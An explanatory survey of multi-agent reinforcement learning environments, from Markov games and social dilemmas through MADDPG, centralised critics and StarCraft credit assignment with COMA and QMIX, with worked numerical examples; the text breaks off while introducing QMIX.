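# Multi-agent and human-agent reinforcement learning environments for testing cooperation and competition

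## Games, learning agents and human players: the basic ideas

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of several agents that learn by trial and error in the same world. An agent is usually a computer program. It observes its surroundings, acts, receives a number called the reward, and learns to make its total reward over time as large as possible. When agents share a world, each one's reward depends on what the others do, which raises questions about cooperation and competition. Researchers can fix the rules of such a world, replay the same encounter thousands of times, and replace one agent with a copy of another, an unfamiliar agent or a human.

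### Markov games

The usual mathematical model is the Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game and have studied since the 1950s. In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought it into machine learning. The theory of the time assumed a single learner, so any other agent had to be part of the scenery, with fixed behaviour. In the version that Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give, a Markov game consists of:

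- a set of agents;
- a set of states, each a full description of the world at one moment, and a rule for drawing the first one;
- a set of actions for each agent (one action from every agent makes up a joint action);
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and joint action;
- a reward function for each agent, which depends on the state, the joint action and the next state.

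"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and joint action, not on how the players got there.

Littman's test case is a game of soccer small enough to run by hand. Players A and B stand on different squares of a grid with four rows and five columns, and one of them has the ball. On each turn, both choose north, south, east, west or stand, and the game carries out the two moves in random order. A player who tries to move into the other's square stays put and, if carrying the ball, loses it to the other player. A scores by carrying the ball into the left goal, and B scores in the right goal.

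Suppose A has the ball in row 2, column 3, and B is just to A's left in column 2. A chooses west and B chooses south. If B moves first, B drops to row 3 and A steps into the empty square with the ball. If A moves first, B blocks the way, so A stays put, and B takes the ball and carries it down to row 3. The transition function therefore gives each of these next states a probability of one half. Both rewards are 0 because nobody has scored. A goal for A would have given A +1 and B −1.

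Both soccer players see the whole board. In many later environments, each agent gets only a partial observation, such as the squares near it or its partner's cards but not its own, and needs some memory of earlier observations to act well. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A policy can be random, and a good soccer policy has to be, because, as Littman points out, a clever defender can block any predictable attacker forever.

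### Shared, opposed and mixed interests

Each moment of a Markov game, taken alone, is a table of payoffs. In the tables below, from Albrecht and colleagues, one player picks the row and the other picks the column. The row player's reward is listed first.

In a shared-reward game all players get the same number. Here the players only have to match:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
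| **B** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Everything in between is a mixed-motive game, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. The prisoner's dilemma is the most famous:

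| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the payoffs are −3 for defecting and −5 for cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, yet two defectors get −3 each, when they could have had −1 each by cooperating. A mixed-motive game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate, is a social dilemma. Mutual defection is this game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. The matching game has two equally good equilibria, (A, A) and (B, B), which creates a different difficulty.

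The designer chooses the reward structure, so the same map can be used for a cooperative, competitive or mixed-motive game. Albrecht and colleagues use a foraging world in which agents collect items on a grid, and some items take two agents to lift. The game is fully cooperative if the designer rewards every agent for every item, and mixed-motive if only the agents that lifted an item are rewarded for it.

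### How an agent learns from reward

An agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all rewards from now on with later ones discounted, rather than just its next reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, as in Littman's soccer game, a goal on this move counts as 1 and a goal ten moves later as about 0.35. The discount factor can also be read as the probability that the game continues after each move, in this case 90%.

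In most of the environments covered here, the policy is a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each action. A policy-gradient method adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, in the direction that raises the expected return. The simplest version plays a whole episode and then makes each action taken more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. This works, but it is noisy, because an agent that was about to score anyway will reinforce whatever it was doing at the time.

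The remedy is to compare. The value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s under its current policy, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then carries on as usual. The difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage: how much better this action is than the agent's normal behaviour in the same spot. In the form that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, derives, the gradient of the expected return J is

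∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken at time t, and E is an average over many episodes. The last factor is the change in θ that would make that action more likely. The advantage sets its sign and size, so actions that turned out better than usual become more frequent and the rest become rarer.

The agent has to estimate its advantages. An actor-critic method does this with two networks, or one network with two outputs. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates V. Each step of the basic loop runs as follows.

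1. The actor picks an action, and the world returns a reward r and a next state s′.
2. The critic's estimate for s′ gives a target, r + γV(s′).
3. The target minus the old estimate V(s) is the error, which serves as a one-sample estimate of the advantage.
4. The critic moves V(s) towards the target.
5. The actor makes the action more likely if the error was positive, less likely if it was negative.

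In the soccer example, A's critic might rate the position in front of B at 0.4. If A slips past B into a position worth 0.7, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and the error is +0.23. If A loses the ball and lands in a position worth −0.5, the target is −0.45 and the error is −0.85. The same move from the same square can therefore produce a positive or negative error, depending on a coin flip. Over many tries the average error is −0.31, so the actor will learn to stop going west.

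The critic's forecast lets the agent learn at every step instead of waiting for the end of the game. It also introduces bias, because an untrained critic forecasts badly. Most systems add up several real rewards before using the forecast, which removes some of the bias but adds noise. Many of the studies in later sections use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits the size of each update, and some give the critic information about all the agents during training.

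### When the other players learn too

The simplest way to train several agents is to let each run this loop on its own and ignore the others. If the others never change, they are in effect part of the environment, as *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) puts it, and the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. But the others are learning as well. A's move west got through half the time when B tended to go south, but it fails every time once B has learned to stand still. The rules of soccer are the same, but what A learned about that move no longer holds. This problem is called non-stationarity, and it undermines the usual proofs that learning will settle down. Albrecht and colleagues note that the known guarantees cover only restricted kinds of game, and some cover only two agents with two actions each.

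Even when learning settles, it can settle on an outcome that is worse for both agents, although their interests don't conflict. In the stag hunt, two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 if the other tries for the stag and 2 if both hunt hares, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting the stag together is best for both and is an equilibrium. Early in training, though, both agents act more or less at random, and against a random partner the stag yields 2 on average and the hare 2.5. Each agent therefore shifts towards hares, which makes the stag even less worthwhile for the other, and they can end up both hunting hares.

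Training a single controller for all the agents can avoid the problem, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so three foragers with six actions each have 216 joint actions. Albrecht and colleagues compared this approach with independent learning on a foraging task for two agents. Both reached the best solution, but the independent learners reached it faster because each had only 6 actions to explore in every state, while the controller had 36. Independent learning remains a standard baseline because it often works despite its weak guarantees.

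### Partners in training and strangers in the test

An agent learning a multiplayer game needs other players to train with. In self-play, one learner controls all the players or plays against copies of itself, often including older ones. There is a good argument for using self-play in two-player zero-sum games. If it converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, and an opponent cannot then gain by departing from equilibrium play. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the point with two small game trees, one competitive and one cooperative. In the competitive game, the agent expects a perfect opponent and plans for a reward of 3, but gets 7 because the human blunders. When the human blunders in the cooperative game, the agent gets only 1, having planned for 8 with a perfect partner.

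The argument depends on convergence. Littman trained two soccer players with ordinary Q-learning, which learns Q directly and always plays the action with the highest estimated value. One practised against a random opponent and the other against a second learner of the same design. Both won more than 99% of their games against a random player. Littman then froze them and trained a new challenger against each. Neither frozen player won a game against its challenger. Two players trained with a method that plans for the worst case won 35% and 37.5% of games against their own challengers, below the 50% that perfect play would secure.

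In shared-reward games, agents that converge to a perfect score together may still fail with other partners. Suppose two agents walk towards each other along a corridor with room for two, and each keeps either to its own right or to its own left. If they choose the same side, they pass and share 1 point. If not, they bump into each other and get 0. At the start of training both choose at random. Eventually, by chance, one of them starts to choose right slightly more often, say 51% of the time. Its partner then earns an average of 0.51 by keeping right and 0.49 by keeping left, so it learns to choose right more often too. Each agent's shift reinforces the other's until both always keep right. In another training run, chance may lead both to keep left. Each run ends with a perfect score and a convention, which is a shared but arbitrary way of acting that works only if the partner follows it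 too.

Now pair agents from different runs, which is called cross-play. With four runs, two of which happened to settle on each side, the scores are:

| | Run 1 (right) | Run 2 (right) | Run 3 (left) | Run 4 (left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 (right)** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Run 2 (right)** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Run 3 (left)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Run 4 (left)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the two standard measures on this kind of grid. The self-play score is the average of the diagonal, here 1. The cross-play score is the average of everything off the diagonal, here 4 out of 12, or 0.33. A large gap between them means the agents depend on conventions from their own training. Coordinating with a stranger gets harder with more options. In a game from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues,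 2020), two strangers must pick the same one of ten identical levers and can expect to succeed one time in ten.

The gap is just as clear in more complex environments. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, cite baseline figures for one kitchen layout of Overcooked V2, a two-player cooking game. Self-play agents average 172 points with their training partner and 36 with a partner from another run. They also report that language models nearly close the gap on that layout when they write their policies as computer programs and test them only against copies. The policies of one model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 200 with themselves and 196 across runs. The programs also worked with those of other model families, which suggests that runs of a single model don't agree merely because they share a background.

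Cross-play between runs of one algorithm is still a mild test, because the partners differ only in their random starting point, while a real stranger would differ in many other ways. Wolski and colleagues built eleven variants of one method for coordinating with unknown partners and paired them in the card game Yokai. Scores were 4.89 within a variant and 4.85 across variants, so for that method in that game, pairing runs of the same variant was a fair substitute for pairing different variants, which takes more work. Neither test includes a partner that thinks differently, such as a person.

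Population training addresses the problem by giving the agent a varied set of partners or opponents instead of one. In the variant that Carroll and colleagues used, the program repeatedly draws pairs from a pool of agents, trains them together, and replaces the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. This works only if the agents in the pool behave differently from one another. Corridor walkers who all train with one another will settle on the same side, and if they keep right, they will still collide with a stranger who keeps left. If the pool holds both kinds of walker, an agent that must choose a side blindly will avoid collisions half the time at best, while one that sees its partner's first step can learn to match it. Variety therefore helps only an agent that can tell what kind of partner it has, and nobody has a reliable method for building a pool that covers the partners an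 agent will meet in practice.

### Where people come in

People enter these studies in three ways, each giving a different kind of evidence. The easiest is through recorded data. Researchers collect games between people and train a model to predict each person's next action from the situation, a technique called behaviour cloning. The trained model, called a human proxy, can then play thousands of games. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games for each of their kitchens, split them in half and trained a separate model on each half. The agent practised with one model and was tested with the other, so it could not do well just by memorising its practice partner. The quality of a proxy is limited by its data. Theirs sometimes got stuck repeating one action forever, until they added a rule that made it take a random step.

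Second, people can serve as live partners or opponents. They adapt to the agent during play, which a proxy frozen after training cannot do, and they have habits absent from the recordings. In Carroll and colleagues' kitchen environments, agents trained with a human model did better than self-play agents when partnered with the proxy. The same pattern held with real people, but it was weaker. Live studies are slow and expensive, so they tend to be small, and much of the field's evidence about "human" partners comes from tests with proxies.

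Finally, people can act as judges, who play with agents or watch them and then report which they preferred, trusted or understood. Their judgments may differ from the score. For example, an agent that does all the work itself may score well, but people may not want to play with it again.

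## The particle world: agents that hunt, signal and deceive

The multi-agent particle environments are small two-dimensional games. The agents are discs that move, collide and, in some games, broadcast symbols. Fixed discs called landmarks serve as goals or obstacles. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) used six of these games to test a new way of training agents together.

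| Task | Situation | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative communication | A speaker knows the colour of the target landmark. A listener sees three landmarks and hears the speaker, but doesn't know which one to go to. | Both earn more the closer the listener is to the target. |
| Cooperative navigation | A team has to cover a set of landmarks. | All share a reward that rises as some agent gets closer to each landmark. Collisions cost points. |
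| Keep-away | Agents know which landmark is the target. Adversaries don't, but can push the agents off it. | Both sides earn more the closer they are to the target. |
| Predator-prey | Slow chasers hunt faster prey among large obstacles. | Each touch earns the chasers points and costs the prey points. |
| Physical deception | A team knows which landmark is the target. A lone adversary doesn't. | The team earns more the closer its nearest member is to the target, and less the closer the adversary is. The adversary earns more the closer it gets. |
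| Covert communication | Alice sends Bob a message and Eve overhears it. Only Alice and Bob have the key. | Alice and Bob gain when Bob reconstructs the message and lose when Eve does. |

In physical deception, only one agent has to reach the target. If the whole team heads there, the adversary can follow, so the team does best by putting one agent on each landmark.

The games are still in use. In *Simple Tag*, the Farama Foundation's maintained version of predator-prey, three chasers pursue one prey, and a touch gives the chasers +10 and the prey −10. The foundation's *A set of communication-oriented environments* lists small changes to rewards and observations since the original code, so old and new scores are not strictly comparable.

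### One critic per agent, with everyone's actions

Lowe and colleagues called their method multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, or MADDPG. It extends DDPG, a single-agent actor-critic method. DDPG's actor turns an observation o into one action, a = μ(o), such as a push of a certain strength and direction, rather than into probabilities over actions. The critic estimates Q(o, a), the return from that action. Because a push can vary smoothly, the program can calculate how Q would change if the push were slightly stronger or slightly further left, and it adjusts the actor's parameters to raise Q.

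If each agent runs DDPG independently, its critic receives only that agent's observation and action. MADDPG keeps the local actors but gives each agent i a centralised critic, Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N), where x contains all the agents' observations and a₁ to a_N are their actions. Each agent needs its own critic because rewards can differ. For example, when a chaser touches its prey, the chaser is rewarded and the prey is penalised.

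1. Every agent acts on its own observation, with some random noise for exploration. The program stores the observations, actions, rewards and next observations in a replay buffer, a memory of up to a million past steps.
2. To update agent i, the program draws a batch of past steps and computes a target for each, y = rᵢ + γQᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′). Here x′ holds the next observations, and each a′ is what that agent's policy would now do there. Slowly updated copies of the networks supply Qᵢ′ and the next actions, so that the target doesn't jump about.
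3. The critic changes so as to shrink the squared error, (Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) − y)².
4. The actor's parameters θᵢ move along the gradient

∇J(θᵢ) = E[ ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∂Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N)/∂aᵢ ], at aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ)

The second factor is how the value changes when agent i changes its own action and the others' actions stay as recorded. The first factor converts that into a change in parameters. After training, the program discards the critics, and each actor chooses actions from its own observation. This approach is called centralised training with decentralised execution. It suits simulated worlds, where the program already has every agent's observations.

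The main argument for the method concerns non-stationarity. In Littman's soccer game, A's move west stopped working once B had learned to stand still. For a critic that records only A's move, the world has changed. For a critic that records both moves, nothing has: west against south still succeeds half the time, and west against stand still fails. In symbols,

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N, π₁, …, π_N) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N)

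so the policies π drop out once the actions are known. Old steps in the replay buffer therefore remain true records of how the world works. The values themselves still drift, because the return from any position depends on what everyone will do later.

The target in step 2 requires the other agents' policies. Lowe and colleagues also tried letting each agent estimate those policies from observed behaviour. In the cooperative communication task, the estimates were fairly inaccurate, but the agents succeeded as often as they did with the true policies.

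### Why the learning signal fades in large teams

Lowe and colleagues also give an example of how ordinary policy gradients fail as teams grow. Each of N agents makes a single choice between 0 and 1. The team gets a reward of 1 if all choose 1, and nothing otherwise. Agent i chooses 1 with probability θᵢ, which starts at 0.5.

The expected reward is J = θ₁θ₂…θ_N, so its gradient for each agent is 0.5^(N−1). This is positive, so every agent should choose 1 more often. But an agent has to estimate the gradient from play, and a single play gives the estimate R/θᵢ if the agent chose 1 and −R/(1−θᵢ) if it chose 0, where R is the reward. R is zero unless all N agents chose 1, so the estimate is 2 with probability 0.5^N and zero otherwise. The chance of a nonzero estimate is therefore one in eight with three agents and one in 1,024 with ten.

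The variance of the estimate falls as N rises, but its average falls faster. With ten agents, the average is only about 3% of the standard deviation.

The printed proposition mistakenly rewards the team whenever all actions match, including when all are zeros. Under that reward, the gradient terms favouring all ones and all zeros cancel exactly at the starting point, so the true gradient is zero and no step is in the right direction. The proof in the appendix instead rewards only all ones, and the result holds for that game.

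### What the trained agents did

Cooperative communication gave the clearest result. After 25,000 episodes, the MADDPG listener reached the target in 84.0% of episodes, against 32.0% for independent DDPG and between 13.6% and 24.8% for four other single-agent methods. A listener that picked one of the three landmarks at random would be right a third of the time. The independent DDPG speaker sent the same symbol whatever the target was, and the listener learned to ignore it and wait in the middle. Lowe and colleagues suggest that the speaker failed to learn because it loses reward when it sends the right symbol but the listener walks the wrong way.

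In physical deception with two landmarks, MADDPG teams reached the target in 94.4% of episodes and MADDPG adversaries in 39.2%. Against independently trained teams, MADDPG adversaries reached it in 59.0% of episodes, more than the 50% expected from guessing, so they had probably learned to infer the target from the teams' movements. In covert communication, Alice sent one of two possible messages. When Alice was trained with MADDPG, Bob identified 96.5% of the messages and Eve identified 52.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

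For predator-prey, Lowe and colleagues swapped the methods between the roles and counted touches per episode:

| Speed of prey | Chasers | Touches of MADDPG prey | Touches of DDPG prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% faster | MADDPG | 11.0 | 16.1 |
| 30% faster | DDPG | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| 100% faster | MADDPG | 0.202 | 0.405 |
| 100% faster | DDPG | 0.298 | 0.321 |

The paper's main comparison favours MADDPG, 16.1 to 10.3, but the rest of the table is more mixed. MADDPG chasers caught the fastest MADDPG prey less often than DDPG chasers did, and with only three training runs per condition it is hard to say why. In cooperative navigation, MADDPG's relative advantage was smaller with a larger team. Three MADDPG agents had 0.209 collisions per episode, compared with 0.375 for DDPG, but with six agents the figures were 1.366 and 1.585.

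MADDPG has since become a baseline for newer methods. *MAGIC* (2026) presents a method based on agents' causal influence on one another and reports that it scores 57.6 in predator-prey, compared with 34.1 for MADDPG.

### Several policies instead of one

A chaser that always trains against the same prey can learn that prey's habits instead of how to hunt in general. Lowe and colleagues addressed this with a policy ensemble, a small form of population training. Each agent has K separate sub-policies, here two or three, and uses one chosen at random in each episode, so its opponents and partners have to cope with all K. Each sub-policy learns from its own replay buffer of the episodes it played.

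Policy ensembles mostly helped one side in each game. In physical deception, an adversary with an ensemble occupied the target for an average of 5.55 frames against single-policy teams, compared with 4.25 for an adversary with a single policy. In the chase game, single-policy chasers touched single-policy prey 0.201 times per episode and ensemble prey 0.125 times. Chasers with an ensemble barely improved on this, touching single-policy prey 0.211 times per episode.

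Agents in the particle world can still do badly with partners they haven't trained with. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of chasers with IPPO, which is PPO with a separate local critic for each agent. The pairs did well against the runner they had trained with, although some chasers left most of the work to their partner. With a new partner or a new runner, performance dropped sharply. Qu and colleagues then trained each chaser with an imaginary partner that tries to lower the chaser's score but has to stay close to the real partner's behaviour. A chaser that relies on its partner does badly when the imaginary one does less, so it learns to do its share. This method slightly lowered performance in training but made the drop with unfamiliar agents much smaller.

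### Does a centralised critic help agents cooperate?

In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) dispute both that centralised critics make cooperation easier and that they make learning less noisy for teams with a shared reward. MADDPG's results had encouraged the view that centralised critics have these benefits.

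The game of ones shows the problem with the noise argument. Suppose three agents each choose 1 half the time and the critics are perfect. A local critic averages over what the teammates might do, so it values choosing 1 at 0.25 and choosing 0 at 0. A centralised critic gives a value of 1 if all three chose 1 and 0 otherwise. An agent's gradient estimate with the centralised critic is 2 in one play out of eight and zero in the rest, while with the local critic it is 0.5 in half the plays and zero in the rest. Both average 0.25, but the variance is 0.44 with the centralised critic and 0.06 with the local one. The centralised critic is right about every play, but the actor doesn't observe its teammates' choices, so the averaging over those choices has to happen in the actor's updates.

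Lyu and colleagues prove the general result that centralised and decentralised critics give the same expected gradient, and that the variance is at least as high with a centralised critic. The proof assumes that the critics have finished learning and that the policies sample their actions, so it doesn't directly cover MADDPG, which trains its actors using the gradient of Q.

Their example on cooperation is the Climb Game, in which two players share the reward in the table:

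| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Against a partner who chooses at random, action 1 yields −6.3 on average, while action 3 yields 3.7 for the row player and 1.7 for the column player. A centralised critic soon learns that (1, 1) is worth 11, but an actor that chooses action 1 receives 11 only when its partner does the same, and it receives −30 just as often. With either kind of critic, the agents settled on (3, 3), worth 5 points, much as players in the stag hunt settle for hare, while a single controller for both players learned to choose (1, 1).

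Across larger tests, including particle predator-prey, centralised and local critics mostly performed alike, though local critics were steadier in several navigation tasks. A centralised critic can learn accurate values sooner because the targets it learns from are less noisy. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis to more kinds of critic and finds that none is clearly best across tasks.

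Extra information can reduce noise when it reveals what kind of partners an agent has. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies teams that include strangers whose policies the learner doesn't control. In its example, six agents earn 1 if all make the same choice, and four strangers spend each episode choosing either mostly 0 or mostly 1. The two learners choose 0 together 80% of the time, so they do much better with strangers who mostly choose 0. A critic that sees the strangers' past moves can subtract the effect of the strangers' behavior from the advantage, which cuts the variance for choosing 0 from 0.221 to 0.124. But if the learners choose 0 only 20% of the time, the same critic raises the variance for that choice to about 0.26, because it now predicts a higher return in the episodes where choosing 0 fails.

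### Measuring coordination directly

Touches and rewards measure a team's success but not whether its members work together, because two chasers that each run at the nearest prey may still catch plenty. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured coordination directly, in a predator-prey game small enough for a table to hold a value for every state and action.

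Two predators hunt two prey on a 5×5 or 8×8 grid. The researchers varied speed (equal, faster predators or faster prey) and stamina (limited or unlimited), and trained each combination for 200,000 episodes with ten random seeds. In independent Q-learning, each agent learns values for its own five moves. In central Q-learning, each team uses its total reward to learn one table of values for all 25 pairs of moves. To choose a move, each agent averages those values over its partner's possible moves. The researchers tested all four combinations, with predators and prey each using either method. The experiment tests central learning more broadly rather than MADDPG's critics.

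| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Splitting up | How often the two predators have different nearest prey |
| Catching together | Share of captures with both predators within one step of the prey |
| Flanking | How often two predators near the same prey are on opposite sides of it |
| Move dependence | How much one predator's move reveals about the other's in the same situation |
| Partner swap | Extra capture time with a partner from another run or a random partner |
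| Pair beats its parts | The pair's gain over random predators, minus what each member gains with a random partner |
| Prey spacing | How far apart the two prey stay |

A team counted as coordinated only if the pair did better than its members did individually and also caught prey together or flanked them more often than random predators did. Atif and colleagues set their predictions and scoring rules for the small grid before measuring.

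On the small grid, predators using central Q-learning caught prey together less often than independent predators in all 12 comparisons. On the large grid, neither method produced coordination. Central Q-learning also did worse in both roles. Its predators took up to 18.2 steps longer to make two captures, and its prey survived up to 24.4 fewer steps. The independent predators' coordination on the small grid was mostly limited to arriving together from the same side.

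There was one exception, in a version where both predators act on the best pair of moves in the table instead of averaging over each other's moves. On the small grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, this cut capture time by 42%, from 40.8 steps to 23.7. The pair did better than its members did individually and flanked more, but it did not meet the full definition because it caught prey together no more often than random predators. On the large grid, the same rule made predators 6 to 15% slower, probably because they lacked experience. In 80 to 94% of visits to a state there, the team had never tried the pair of moves that its table ranked highest.

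The tie-breaking rule also changed which method did better on the large grid. In the usual code, independent Q-learning breaks ties by taking the first move on the list, while central Q-learning picks among tied moves at random. With these defaults, independent learners had shorter episodes in five of six settings when playing against other independent learners. When both methods broke ties at random, central learners had shorter episodes in five. Values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried moves had the highest estimated values and tied with one another. The first move on the list was a step to the right, so agents that broke ties by taking it tended to drift in the same direction. This raised their move dependence and could have been mistaken for teamwork, although none of them met the definition of coordination.

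A single predator can catch prey in this game, so teamwork is possible but not required. Atif and colleagues built a version that requires two predators for a capture but did not run it, so they did not test the case where central learning can help most.

### Critics that grow with the team

A MADDPG critic takes in every agent's observation and action, so its input grows with the number of agents. Lowe and colleagues suggested limiting the input to nearby agents, and Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026) did so in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*. Their critic receives data only from its own agent and the two nearest others. In cooperative navigation with three to nine agents, this version matched or outperformed full MADDPG, with the largest gain at five agents. In the adversarial games, it made little difference to the rewards.

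The cost of a large input may be much greater in harder worlds. Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik (2025), in *CAMAR*, built a benchmark with similar physics in which 8 or 32 agents must each reach their own goal without hitting obstacles or one another. The share of agents that reached their goals was:

| Method | Critic | Random obstacles | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | centralised | 83.0% | 56.8% |
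| IPPO | local | 41.0% | 21.3% |
| Independent DDPG | local | 33.5% | 16.7% |
| MADDPG | centralised | 4.1% | 2.7% |

MAPPO is PPO with a centralised critic. The two PPO methods trained for 20 million steps and the two DDPG methods for 2 million, so only comparisons within each pair are fair. Centralising the critic doubled PPO's success but severely reduced DDPG's.

Pshenitsyn and colleagues offer two explanations for MADDPG's failure. Its critic has a long input, and all agents share that critic, which learns from their average and so obscures each agent's contribution. They tested the second explanation by giving each of eight agents its own critic, as in Lowe and colleagues' original design. MADDPG still scored zero, while independent DDPG reached 77%. That makes the long input the more likely explanation, but the test didn't shorten it, and MAPPO's critic also has to handle information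 about the whole team. MAPPO also differs from MADDPG in that its critic estimates V, so it doesn't need the agents' actions as input, and it learns from newly collected experience instead of a replay buffer. The experiments don't test the effects of these differences separately.

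## StarCraft combat: how a team shares credit for a win

Most particle games have only a few agents, but a StarCraft battle can have 27 on one side. These agents all receive the same reward, so a win gives little information about what each agent's actions contributed.

StarCraft II is a commercial strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) keeps only the fighting and turns it into 14 cooperative tasks, known together as SMAC. A separate agent controls each unit in an army that one player would normally command, and the game's built-in script controls the enemy.

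An agent sees the position, type and health of units within a distance of 9 but can attack only enemies within 6, so it has to approach before it fires. It can't tell a distant teammate from a dead one. On each step it moves north, south, east or west, attacks a chosen enemy, or stops. The team's shared reward counts the damage it deals, plus 10 points for each kill and 200 for winning, and the designers scale the total so that a team can earn at most about 20. A battle that runs out of time counts as a loss.

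Winning takes tactics that human players also practise. Units should concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time, without wasting shots on one that is already dying. Ranged units can make enemies chase them while staying far enough away to take little damage. On the map *corridor*, six fighters have to block a narrow passage against 24 smaller ones. A simple script that sends the whole team at the nearest enemy wins 90% of battles on one easy map, but none on nine of the 14 maps.

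### Who earned the reward?

Suppose two marines, A and B, can each fire or wander off. A has the better target, so A's shot adds 6 to the team's return and B's adds 4:

| | B fires | B wanders |
|---|---|---|
| **A fires** | 10 | 6 |
| **A wanders** | 4 | 0 |

Early in training, each marine fires half the time, and the average return is 5. In one battle, marine A fires, marine B wanders, and the team gets a return of 6. A method that compares the team's return with the average gives both marines an advantage of +1, so B becomes more likely to wander.

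The mistake averages out. When A wanders too, B's wandering has an advantage of −5, which brings its average advantage to −2. But B needs many battles to learn this, and in a team of 27, the other 26 marines add noise. Researchers call this difficulty the credit assignment problem.

### COMA: change one action, keep the rest

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced an actor-critic method, COMA, that gives each agent its own advantage. Its centralised critic estimates Q(s, **a**), the return when the team takes the joint action **a** in state s. Agent i's advantage is

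Aᵢ(s, **a**) = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) · Q(s, (**a**₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ))

where the sum runs over every action a′ᵢ that agent i could have taken, hᵢ is what it has observed and done so far, and **a**₋ᵢ is what its teammates actually did. The second term, the counterfactual baseline, is the return the team could expect if only agent i chose again.

In the battle above, B's baseline is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, so its advantage is 6 − 8 = −2. A's baseline is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, so its advantage is +3. B now gets the right signal from a single battle. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the gradient as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's own action.

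An older technique, difference rewards, replaces an agent's action with a default action and compares the two rewards. This usually requires an extra simulation for each agent, and someone has to choose the default. COMA instead uses its critic to estimate a baseline, which is the average value of the agent's possible actions, weighted by its own policy. The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs a value for each of the agent's actions, so the program can compute the baseline in a single pass. This is harder when actions are continuous, because they can't all be listed. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) returns to default actions for that case.

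Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in the original StarCraft, with agents that could see no further than they could shoot. With five marines on each side, COMA won 81% of battles. A version with the same kind of critic but an ordinary baseline won 71%, and agents with local critics won 58% or 63%, depending on what the critic estimated. Across four maps, the counterfactual baseline raised the win rate by 4 to 10 percentage points.

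COMA did much worse in SMAC. In Samvelyan and colleagues' tests, it lost to independent Q-learning on eight of the 14 maps and beat it on one. They attribute this to COMA learning only from recent battles, while Q-learning reuses old ones from a replay buffer, a disadvantage that COMA's better credit assignment didn't overcome.

### QMIX: individual values that agree with the team's

*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) has no actor. Instead, each agent has a network that estimates Qᵢ, a score for each of its actions given what it has observed, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. The difficulty is training these scores from the team's reward so that the agents' separate choices together form the best joint action.

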